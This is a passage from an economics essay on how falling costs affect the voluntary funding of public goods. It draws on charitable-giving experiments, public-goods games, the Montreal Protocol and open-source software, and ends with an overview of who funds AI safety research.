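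The four companies from earlier examples fund 30 safety tests at $40,000 each, when 45 would be efficient. If running a test also gives a company's staff experience worth $8,000, the test's net cost to the company is $32,000. The companies then fund 34 tests, the efficient number rises to 46, and the provision ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

However, the ratio of voluntary to efficient provision need not improve. The private benefit reduces the net cost in both the voluntary and the efficient conditions, so it works like a price cut. If demand has a constant elasticity, a price cut leaves the ratio unchanged.

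When production gets cheaper, how far a provider's net cost falls depends on how much of the private benefit remains. Suppose the cost of a test falls from $40,000 to $20,000. If the staff still gain $8,000 worth of experience, the net cost falls from $32,000 to $12,000, a fall of more than 60 per cent. But if AI agents now run the test and the staff learn nothing from it, the net cost falls only to $20,000. If the private benefit is credit for money spent, it halves along with the cost, so the net cost also halves.

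If a test cost less than $8,000, a company whose staff still learned as much from it would run tests even if nobody else used the results. It would continue until its staff had little left to learn from further tests. It would still decide without considering the benefit to the other three companies.

### When contributions rise together

In the standard model, a provider cuts back when others do more. In the four-company example, each extra test elsewhere lowers the value of a company's next test by $2,000. But running tests may also give staff experience that helps them use the tests other companies publish, and that experience would be worth more when other companies publish more. If each extra test elsewhere raises this private benefit of the company's next test by $3,000, that next test becomes worth $1,000 more overall, and the company runs more tests.

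Cornes and Sandler call the private and public products complements in this case. They show that contributions can also rise together without complementarity if people want much more of either product as they get richer, because other people's contributions act like a rise in income.

Gifts and price cuts have larger effects when contributions rise together. Suppose each of two providers adds half a test for every extra test someone else runs. If a charity donates one test, each provider adds half a test, then a quarter in response to the other's half, and so on. Each ends up adding one, so the donated test raises the total by three. For two identical providers, Cornes and Sandler show that this process settles down only if each responds less than one for one. If only one provider got a cheaper technology, the others would also do more research instead of leaving the work to it.

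Their main evidence comes from NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected all its members at once, and the prediction that allies would spend less when others spent more held up well. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, European allies also had to be ready to fight a conventional war on their own soil. Nuclear and conventional forces became complements. Murdoch and Sandler therefore predicted that an ally's spending would fall less when the others spent more, or would even rise. Data for nine allies strongly supported this prediction, although other changes in the 1970s could also have affected military budgets.

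### Warm glow

For a donor, the private product may be warm glow, the satisfaction of giving. In James Andreoni's 1990 model of "impure altruism", donors care about their own consumption, the total amount of the public good, and the size of their own gift.

Warm glow can raise provision a great deal. Suppose ten providers each have an income of 100 and would each spend a tenth of it on the public good if alone. If they care only about the total, they spend 11 between them. If each also values its own contribution, g, half as much as the total, G, so that utility is x^0.85 × G^0.10 × g^0.05, they spend 66, while the efficient amount rises from 100 to 150. The provision ratio therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.44. As more providers joined, it would stay above 0.37, whereas without warm glow it would shrink towards zero.

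One can object that the purpose of research is its results, so the donors' pleasure should not count towards the efficient level. If it is excluded, the efficient amount is 105 and the ratio is 0.63. Whether or not it counts, the unit cost cancels out, as in the Cobb–Douglas benchmark, so cheaper research does not change the proportional shortfall.

The result is different if donors care only about how much money they give, which Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, describe as pure warm glow. Giving a dollar always costs the donor a dollar of private consumption, however much research it buys, so the unit cost of research does not affect the donor's decision. If research becomes twice as cheap, the donor gives the same amount and the money buys twice as much.

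With fixed donations, voluntary provision is proportional to 1/p. The efficient level depends on the people who benefit. If their demand has a constant elasticity ε, then:

R ∝ p^(ε−1)

When the cost halves, R rises by 41 per cent if ε is 0.5 and falls by half if ε is 2. R can also exceed 1. Suppose donors take over the funding of safety tests from the four companies and give a fixed $1.2 million. That pays for 30 tests at $40,000 each and 60 at $20,000, although at the lower price the efficient number is 47 and the companies have no use for more than 49.

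In all these warm-glow examples, spending doesn't change when the cost falls. The same would be true if donors cared only about the total and had Cobb–Douglas preferences. So constant spending is compatible with a ratio that rises, falls or stays the same.

### When better technology leaves everyone worse off

Sometimes people can buy the private and public products separately as well as together. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) finds that in this case, under reasonable conditions, a market in goods that combine the two can harm both the environment and social welfare.

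Chan and Dinelli (2017), in *An Impure Theory of Public Expenditure*, explain Kotchen's model with three things a household can buy. Ordinary electricity provides only power, carbon offsets provide only pollution reduction, and green electricity provides some of each. An improvement in green electricity can raise or lower total pollution reduction and can leave every household worse off.

For example, suppose ten people have $100 each, and ordinary electricity and pollution reduction each cost $1 per unit. At first, $1 spent on green electricity buys 0.95 units of electricity and 0.05 units of pollution reduction, which is no better than buying the two separately. After the technology improves, $1 buys 0.99 units of electricity and still 0.05 units of pollution reduction. Everyone gives electricity and pollution reduction equal weight and switches readily between them, with an elasticity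 of substitution of 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by each person | 90.9 | 95.4 |
| Pollution reduction by all ten | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| Each person's utility | 90.9 | 89.8 |

After the improvement, a dollar's worth of green electricity includes pollution reduction that would cost 5 cents to buy as offsets. The other 95 cents buys 0.99 units of power, so power now costs about 96 cents a unit, while offsets still cost $1. People therefore use more power and spend less on offsets, and the total reduction falls. Each person gains a little from cheaper power but loses more because the other nine now reduce pollution less.

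This can happen only if people buy offsets as well as green electricity. If they bought only ordinary and green electricity, they would reduce pollution further by switching from ordinary to green. Better green electricity would make that switch cheaper, so provision would rise. The equivalent risk in AI safety is that a funder who pays for useful products with some safety research built in, and also for separate safety research, could cut the separate grants when the products improve.

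Chan and Dinelli prove that an agreement on cost shares rules out the worst result. Under the agreement, each person pays a fixed fraction of the public good's total cost, and the fractions add up to one. Someone with a share of a tenth pays a tenth of the cost of each extra unit, whoever provides it. If the shares reflect how much each person values the good, everyone wants the same total, and that total is efficient.

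Better technology then lets everyone afford more at their existing share. If total provision rises or stays the same, everyone gains. If it falls, the shares may change so that some people pay more and lose overall, but the people whose shares shrink must gain. Since the ten people in the example are identical, they would all gain.

The shares are hard to set because people have a reason to understate how much they value the good. Chan and Dinelli suggest using income or voting results as a rough guide, and think the scheme suits small groups, such as countries negotiating over climate change. A handful of AI companies or large foundations would also be a small group.

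### Matches, rebates and the price of giving

If a sponsor matches donations one for one, a $1 gift adds $2 to the charity's income, which halves the donor's cost of each result. Economists have used matches in real fundraising campaigns to see how people respond when their money achieves more.

For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) wrote to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American non-profit. A third of them, chosen at random, received an ordinary appeal. The others were told that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave. The match offer raised donors' own giving by 19 per cent, from 81 to 97 cents per letter, and made people 22 per cent more likely to give. Karlan and List estimated the price elasticity of donors' own giving at 0.30, or 0.225 after tax.

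The size of the match made no difference. Donors gave 94 cents per letter with the one-for-one match, $1.03 with two for one, and 94 cents with three for one. Pure warm glow predicts this, but donors who want results and have a price elasticity of exactly 1 would also give the same amount. Some recipients may also have taken the match for a marketing trick and ignored it, which would hide a response to price. Local politics apparently mattered more than the size of the match, since nearly all of the effect of offering one came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where giving rose by 55 per cent.

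People who hear about a match also learn that somebody has confidence in the project. Huck and Rasul separated this effect from the price effect using an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera for a project with disadvantaged children. They randomly assigned opera-goers to four groups of about 3,750. One group received a plain appeal. Another learned that an anonymous donor had already pledged €60,000. The other two learned that the donor would use up to €60,000 to match gifts, at 50 per cent for one group and 100 per cent for the other.

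| Appeal | Average gift | Average amount the opera received per gift |
|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | €74 | €74 |
| Large donor, no match | €132 | €132 |
| 50 per cent match | €101 | €151 |
| 100 per cent match | €92 | €185 |

Mentioning the large donor raised the average gift by 78 per cent without changing the price of giving. Adding a match reduced people's own gifts. About 4 per cent of people gave, and the proportion did not differ significantly between groups.

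A one-for-one match seems to have raised the average gift by 24 per cent compared with the plain appeal, but lowered it by 30 per cent compared with the appeal that mentioned the large donor. The second comparison is the better guide to a fall in production costs, because donors don't learn of a generous sponsor when production gets cheaper. On that comparison, the price elasticity of the amount received is 0.53 between no match and the 50 per cent match, and 1.12 between the 50 and 100 per cent matches. Huck and Rasul reject pure warm glow and conclude that these donors behaved like ordinary consumers who care about their own consumption and about how much the project receives. The estimates are rough, because each group had fewer than 160 gifts.

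Other experiments also give little evidence that matches greatly increase what donors give. Karlan, List and Shafir, in *Small matches and charitable giving*, used two mailings to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that matches increased giving, though they tended to encourage active supporters to give. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, by Daniel Rondeau and John List, reports that announcing a large unconditional gift raised contributions in the field, while offering to match donations did not.

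Studies of the price of giving can appear to disagree because they measure different things. Karlan and List's elasticity of 0.30 covers only the donors' own gifts. Huck and Rasul's figures include the match, which for a small change in price adds exactly 1 to the elasticity. If donors don't react to a match, the elasticity of their own giving is 0 and the elasticity of the amount the charity receives is 1.

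A government can also lower the price of giving with a tax rebate. If it refunds half of every donation, a donor can get $2 to a charity for $1, just as with a one-for-one match. In a model where donors care only about what the charity receives, the two schemes should have the same effect. *Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2018) explains why they differ when donors also enjoy giving. The rebate lowers the price of giving itself, since donors can write a $2 cheque that costs them $1. The match lowers only the price of what the charity receives, since donors still pay $1 for every $1 cheque they write.

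Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm estimated both responses from twelve years of donations to a university in Indiana. For 19 months, some donors could have their gifts matched one for one. Comparing the change in their giving with that of other donors gave an elasticity of 1.2 for the amount received. Throughout the twelve years, state residents could also claim a tax credit worth half of their donation, up to $400. Many gave exactly enough to get the full credit. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm used the size of this cluster to estimate an elasticity of only about 0.2.

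At these elasticities, halving the price with a match would raise the university's income from donors by about 130 per cent, including the match, while halving it with a rebate would raise that income by 15 per cent. The estimates rule out donors who care only about results and donors who care only about giving. But they come from one university, and the two groups of donors differed, which may explain some of the gap.

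Earlier experiments had also found much larger responses to matches than to rebates. Part of the gap in laboratory experiments may come from their design, since a participant with $10 can send at most $10 to a charity under a rebate but up to $20 under a one-for-one match.

Research on taxes gives some reason to doubt that the response to rebates is so small. Huck and Rasul cite a 2005 review by John Peloza and Piers Steel that covered 69 studies, almost all American, and found an average elasticity of 1.1. The estimates vary a lot, and a study of French tax incentives found only 0.2 to 0.6. In *What is the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving?*, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm likewise contrast the wide range of results from taxes with the small, better-identified elasticities from matches.

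Karlan and List cite American tax research in which giving responded more to lasting price changes (elasticities of 0.79 to 1.26) than to temporary ones (0.40 to 0.61). Matches usually last weeks or months, while a fall in the cost of research may be permanent, so experiments with matches could understate how much donors would eventually respond to cheaper research.

### Why a donor's elasticity does not give the provision ratio

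Putting these elasticities into R = n^(−ε) gives very different results for the same donors. With ten funders, the university's match elasticity of 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.06, so the donors would appear to supply about a sixteenth of the efficient level. Its rebate elasticity of 0.2 gives 0.63, or nearly two thirds of that level.

The ε in the formula describes demand for the result alone, so neither figure is right. A match elasticity mixes that demand with warm glow. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm show that warm glow makes donors less willing to swap consumption for results when the match rate rises, but strengthens the effect of the match on their income, so one can't say in advance whether warm glow raises or lowers the elasticity. A rebate elasticity is closer to an ordinary price effect, but it too reflects the wish to give, since a rebate makes giving cheaper.

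Other private benefits cause the same problem. Suppose the four companies have an elasticity of 1 and gain $8,000 worth of staff experience from each test. When the cost of a test falls from $40,000 to $20,000, the net cost falls from $32,000 to $12,000 and the companies fund 167 per cent more tests. An observer who knew only the full cost would calculate an elasticity of about 1.4 instead of 1, and a ratio of 0.14 instead of 0.25.

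Donor elasticities are more useful for predicting voluntary provision itself. A fall in the cost of research resembles a match, because each dollar achieves more but costs the donor the same. If the cost halved, funders would pay for about 41 per cent more research with an elasticity of 0.5, and 130 per cent more with an elasticity of 1.2.

Estimating the change in the efficient level requires separate evidence about how much more research would be worth to the people who benefit from it. If the efficient level doubled while funders paid for 41 per cent more research, the provision ratio would fall by 29 per cent. If the efficient level rose by only a fifth, the same increase in funded research would raise the ratio by 18 per cent.

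## Checking the predictions against experiments and earlier falls in cost

In a laboratory, unlike in studies of real donors, the experimenter sets how much the public good is worth to each player, so we know the predicted and efficient contributions before anyone plays. Real falls in cost are messier, but they include things laboratory experiments leave out, such as treaties, new inventions and changes in the private rewards for contributing.

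### The contribution game

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, describe the standard game. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays only its owner. A token in the group account pays the same amount to every member, whoever put it there. The return, M, is what each member earns from a token in the group account, as a fraction of what it would have earned its owner in the private one. If a player starts with z tokens and contributes m of them, then:

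Earnings = (z − m) + M × (total tokens in the group account)

Suppose four people play and M is 0.3. A player who contributes a token gives up 1, and each of the four players receives 0.3, so the contributor loses 0.7 while the group as a whole gains 0.2. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, whatever the others do, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. Both statements hold whenever M is below 1 and n × M is above 1. The efficient contribution is every token, so the provision ratio, R, is the share of tokens that people contribute.

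When the public good gets cheaper, a token buys more of it and M rises. A 60 per cent fall in unit cost, for example, raises M from 0.30 to 0.75. In theory R should stay at zero until M reaches 1 and then jump to 1, much as a single provider starts paying for an all-or-nothing good once it costs less than the provider's own benefit from it.

### What players do when the return rises

Real players contribute much more than zero, and they contribute more as the return rises, even when it is well below 1. Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran the game in 1984 with groups of four and ten. The groups of four contributed an average of 19 per cent of their tokens at a return of 0.30 and 57 per cent at 0.75. The groups of ten contributed 33 and 59 per cent respectively.

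*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) used the same group sizes and returns to separate the effect of group size from that of the return. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, as it would if the good became crowded. With the return held constant, groups of ten did no worse than groups of four. Players still responded to the return at the end of the game. *Heterogenous demand for public goods* (Fisher, Isaac and colleagues, 1995) summarises the 24 sessions and reports that players in the final round contributed 3.65 per cent of the efficient amount at a return of 0.30 and 26.35 per cent at 0.75.

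So R rose when the good got cheaper, but the other measures of the shortfall lead to a different conclusion. The table shows them per token a player holds, calculated from the 1984 averages for groups of four. One unit of the good costs one token before the fall in cost and 0.4 tokens after it.

| Measure | Return 0.30 | Return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Provision ratio, R | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Gap in spending (tokens) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
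| Gap in units | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Welfare loss (tokens) | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The ratio triples, yet the welfare loss grows fivefold, because the group loses 0.2 for each token kept at the lower return and 2 at the higher one. This increase outweighs the fall in the number of tokens kept.

In most of these experiments, different groups faced different returns. Kim and Walker (1984) came closer to an actual fall in cost by raising the return during play, from 0.02 to 0.05 and then to 0.07, and contributions rose significantly each time. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they tried to make five players think they belonged to a group of 100, and nobody knows whether the players believed it.

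In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Zelmer (2003) pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that a higher return significantly raised average contributions. Letting players talk and keeping the same people together also raised them. Contributions were lower when players had taken part in such games before or started with unequal numbers of tokens.

### Why cheaper goods attract more contributions

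Players who care somewhat about the group's total earnings would behave roughly like this. Suppose a player values each extra token of group earnings at λ, on top of their own earnings. Contributing one token costs the player 1 − M and raises the group's total by nM − 1, so the player contributes if:

λ ≥ (1 − M) / (nM − 1)

With a higher return, a contributor gives up less in private earnings and the group gains more, so a person needs less concern for the group to contribute. The table compares this threshold of concern with the 1984 results.

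| Group size | Return | Group's earnings from one token | Lowest λ at which a player contributes | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.125 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 59% |

The formula can also explain a result that surprised most economists. Isaac and colleagues ran 87 further experiments with 1,908 people, some in groups of 40 and 100. At a return of 0.30, these large groups provided the good more efficiently than the small ones, and raising their return to 0.75 made no clear difference. In a group of 40, the threshold is only 0.06 at a return of 0.30, so almost anyone with some concern for the group would contribute at either return. Contributions fell to the level of the small groups only when the return was 0.03. At that return, a token earns a group of 40 a total of 1.2, the same as it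 earns a group of four at 0.30.

Most of the players in the large groups earned course credit instead of cash, up to three points on their final grade, and had days to make each decision. Three sessions that paid cash to groups of 40 gave similar results, so the method of payment probably doesn't explain the finding.

People may contribute out of concern for the group, or because they expect enough others to join in for the contributors to come out ahead. At a return of 0.30, coming out ahead takes four contributors, which is everybody in a group of four, but at 0.75 it takes only two. Both explanations predict that contributions rise as the good gets cheaper, and the experiments don't show which is right.

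Fisher and colleagues tested what happens when the cost differs within a group. In each of ten groups of four, two members had a return of 0.30 and two had 0.75, and the pairs swapped returns halfway through. Total contributions were between those of groups where everyone had the low return and groups where everyone had the high one. But this game can't show whether providers cut back when another provider gets a cheaper technology. The main reason to cut back would be that an extra token is worth less when others contribute more, and in this game its value stays the same.

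### When people decide only once

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, found that doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8, which is equivalent to halving the cost, did not significantly change contributions. The 952 participants, some online and some in a laboratory, each made a single decision in a group of four without being told what the others did. The main experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the pooled data, and Struwe and colleagues had expected about 15 based on earlier games.

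This result matters for real causes because many people contribute only once. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) gives the example of donations for crisis relief. But it conflicts with a 2020 online experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, in which contributions rose from below 40 per cent to almost 70 per cent as the return rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The pattern was similar in the first decision alone. It therefore seems too early to conclude that people need repeated play before they respond to cost. Repeated games are in any case the closer comparison for funders who make grants every year and see each other's results.

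### Whether the players understand the game

In most versions of the game, people start by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less each round. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, by Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, describes a typical example with 40 players and a return of 0.5. In the first round, 20 per cent of decisions were to contribute nothing, and by the eleventh round this had risen to 70 per cent.

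*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* sets out two rival explanations. Players may be willing to cooperate but become disappointed when others contribute less than they had hoped, or they may misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn how to earn more.

Confusion could also explain why contributions rise with the return. When the return is 0.30, a player who contributes a token by mistake loses 0.70 of its value. At 0.75 the player loses 0.25, and so has less reason to notice the mistake and correct it. Contributions would then stay higher when the good is cheap, even if nobody cared about the group.

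Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the two explanations using data from 237 games and found that the decline was better explained by confused players learning from their earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* supports this finding. Some people in its experiment played with computers that chose at random, and they still learned to contribute less, even though they had no partners to be disappointed in.

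Other researchers reply that explaining the game makes little difference. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which researchers told some players which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group. Those players' contributions did not differ significantly from other players' contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made everyone pass a quiz before playing, and found afterwards that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game. But the quiz may have taught people the game, so this figure is weak evidence of how well players understood earlier experiments without one.

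An older experiment by Andreoni suggests that neither side has a complete explanation. He kept some groups of five together for ten rounds and reshuffled others after every round. In the last round, people who stayed together contributed an average of 5.8 of their 50 tokens, while those in reshuffled groups contributed 12.2. Both had ten rounds to learn, so learning alone doesn't easily explain the difference, although people in reshuffled groups may learn more slowly because their partners keep changing.

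Confusion probably explains part of the early contributions and part of their decline, so the final rounds are a safer guide than the averages. In Isaac and Walker's final rounds, contributions were still much higher at the higher return.

### Games in which theory predicts some contribution

In games where a selfish player should contribute nothing, every mistake looks like generosity, because contributions can't be negative. Economists have therefore designed games in which a selfish player should contribute something, but less than the efficient amount. These games are also closer to the standard model, in which voluntary provision is rarely zero.

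In the first such games, which used smoothly curved payoffs, average contributions stayed near half of the tokens whether theory predicted 20, 25, 35 or 50 per cent. Menietti and colleagues suggest that players found the payoffs hard to follow. With a smooth curve, players also lose less from a wrong choice the closer it is to the best one.

Their own games use payoffs made up of straight segments. Each token up to a certain number earns its owner a fixed profit, and each token beyond that number brings a fixed loss. The table shows the results, with R calculated from the average contributions.

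| Game | Predicted contribution | Efficient contribution | Average contribution | Predicted R | Observed R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 3 | 7 | 3.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Four players, low prediction | 3 | 9 | 4.08 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Four players, high prediction | 7 | 9 | 6.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

In all three games, the most common choice was exactly the predicted one, and it became more common with practice. Errors tended towards the middle of the range, which raised contributions when the prediction was low and reduced them when it was high. In the four-player games, the predicted contribution rose by 4 tokens and the actual contribution rose by about 2.6.

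This is fairly good evidence for the standard model of voluntary provision, at least among people who have had time to learn. It doesn't test the Cobb–Douglas result that R stays constant when the cost falls, because these games change the contribution that is best for the individual but not the efficient contribution, while a fall in unit cost usually changes both.

Communication can change contributions more than cost does. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) ran a one-round game with groups of up to eight people. About 31 per cent contributed when they could not discuss the game, compared with 72 per cent when they could, even though discussion did not change their payoffs and nobody could enforce a promise. Outside the laboratory, costs often fall while the providers are negotiating, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in contributions the lower cost caused.

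### The chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once had many uses, including in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. They damage the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Different countries' cuts in CFCs add up, as cuts in carbon emissions do, so the case fits the standard model well.

Countries first restricted CFCs where substitutes were already cheap. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned them in most spray cans, although no treaty required it. Refrigeration, foam and electronics had no cheap substitutes, and CFC use in those industries kept growing.

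In September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions required them to stop almost completely by 1996. Substitutes got cheaper over the same period. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency expected a 50 per cent cut to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45.

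The treaty probably caused much of this fall in cost. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had wound down its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it as controls became more likely. Once governments had committed to cuts, companies could count on a market for substitutes. We therefore can't tell from this case what a fall in cost would have achieved by itself.

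Economists disagree about how much the treaty added to what countries would have done anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) applied the model of voluntary provision to the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s, before most of the treaty's limits took effect. They found that richer countries tended to cut more, and that the pattern of cuts was consistent with each country acting in its own interest. They interpreted the original treaty as largely symbolic, because governments already wanted to make the cuts it required.

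In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives the treaty more credit, but he agrees that some countries had strong reasons to act alone. He cites official American estimates from 1988 that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. Even if no other country joined in, the cuts would bring it benefits worth $1,373 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If every country joined in, its benefits would be $3,575 billion.

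But countries with less to gain could have stayed out, and factories could have moved to them. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and from 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined. Barrett argues that these measures made joining worthwhile for nearly every country.

The two accounts can be reconciled because Murdoch and Sandler study the first few years, while Barrett's argument matters most for the later ones. Self-interest can explain why rich countries started early, but it explains much less convincingly why almost every country eventually gave up CFCs.

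World consumption of CFCs fell by roughly nine tenths, from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. Because the benefits far exceeded the costs, a nearly complete phase-out was probably efficient from the start, so the efficient level of cuts had little room to rise as substitutes got cheaper. As in the earlier examples of satiation, the shortfall shrank both proportionally and in tonnes. But the nine tenths is not a voluntary provision ratio, since trade restrictions and payments caused some of the cuts. Demand for protection had also grown, as scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon afterwards had strong evidence that CFCs were causing it.

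### Open-source software after AI coding tools

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change without paying. Volunteers and companies write it, and each project has maintainers who decide which contributions to accept. AI tools have greatly reduced the work needed to write code since 2021, when GitHub introduced Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) estimates that Copilot led to a modest rise, of about 6 per cent, in the code contributed to projects. Contributions also took longer to merge, because people had more to discuss.

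Some of the work moved to the reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that less experienced contributors accounted for most of the gain. The experienced developers at the centre of each project reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. They compared maintainers of popular projects, who got free access to Copilot from GitHub, with similar developers who just missed out. Those with access spent about 12 per cent more of their activity on coding and 25 per cent less on managing projects. This and the earlier finding could both be true, since a tool can save maintainers time when they use it themselves but take up more of their time when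 everyone else uses it. All three studies concern early tools. Today's agents can write and submit a whole contribution, so the effects may now be much larger in either direction.

Finished software can take more work to produce even when AI makes it faster to write. Suppose a contribution takes eight hours to write and two to review, and maintainers accept half of what they receive. Each accepted contribution then takes 20 hours of work, four of them by reviewers. If AI cuts the writing to one hour but maintainers accept only a tenth of a larger number of submissions, each accepted contribution takes 30 hours, 20 of them by reviewers. The total rises by half because reviewers spend 16 more hours while contributors save only six.

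Something like this happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's payments for reports of security flaws after a stream of worthless AI-generated reports. Yet a few months earlier, he had praised a researcher whose AI tools found dozens of real bugs in curl. People can evidently use AI to contribute useful work to a project if they check the results before sending them.

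*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes a different problem, which would arise even if every contribution were good. In "vibe coding", a person tells an AI agent what they want and the agent builds it, often from open-source packages. The person doesn't read the packages' documentation, report bugs or notice who made them. Many maintainers depend on that attention for their reputation, for customers or for donations. In the paper's model, AI makes software cheaper to produce but also weakens these rewards. If maintainers earn only from direct contact with users, fewer of them share their work, and society can be worse off despite the gain in productivity.

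In the earlier analysis of joint products, the net cost to the provider may rise even when the cost of production falls. Suppose a new feature costs a maintainer $1,000 in time and attracts users who buy $600 worth of paid extras, so its net cost is $400. AI halves the production cost to $500, but agents don't buy extras, so sales fall to $50 and the net cost rises to $450. With a price elasticity of 1, the maintainer supplies 11 per cent fewer features. The efficient number of features depends on the full cost, because the sales were only a transfer from users to the maintainer. Since the full cost has halved, the efficient number doubles, and R falls by 56 per cent.

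Such losses can be large, as in the case of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing websites. Its founder, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although more people than ever were using the toolkit. The company sold its paid products mainly through the documentation.

One company's revenue can't show that voluntary provision as a whole is falling, and the Copilot studies found that contributions grew. Many contributors also work for companies that need the software, and they lose nothing when strangers stop reading the documentation. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* proposes paying maintainers in other ways, not slowing the adoption of AI. For example, AI platforms could share some of their revenue with the projects their agents use.

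Researchers have measured changes in output and reviewing time, but nobody has measured the efficient level, so we don't know whether R has risen or fallen. The efficient level could have risen, because cheaper coding makes more shared software worth writing, or fallen, because people can now generate a small program for themselves when they would once have needed a shared package.

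## Reaching a judgement on AI safety research

It is hard to judge whether AI safety research is underfunded. Figures for what foundations give are fairly good, but those for what companies spend are poor, and estimates of the right amount to spend range from nothing to almost 30 per cent of national income. We therefore can't calculate the provision ratio, but we can still ask whether cheaper research is likely to raise or lower it.

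### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
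| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

The total for 2026 is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, because funders give through one another. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. By November, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area. Much of the money pays for policy work, training and events rather than research.

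Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the total. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

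A few individuals fund most of these foundations. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, originally the fund's only donor, put in $34 million. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. Smaller donors contribute much less in total. Manifund's own platform, where anyone can back a listed project, distributed about $7 million in the first ten months of 2026.

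New donors have been slow to arrive. According to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. That may change soon. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years.

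AI companies support some outside safety research. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, and the data company Mercor has committed $5 million. The industry's joint AI Safety Fund has been small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants of just over $5 million to 11 projects, and Manifund says the fund now appears to be winding down.

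The companies' spending on their own research is probably much larger, but they rarely disclose it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic that covers one week of that month. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. If half of that went on research and development, which is only a guess, safety work's 6 per cent share would be about $300 million a quarter. A year at that rate would cost roughly as much as all of Coefficient Giving's grants. But much of this work makes Anthropic's own products safer, and only part of it is a public good.

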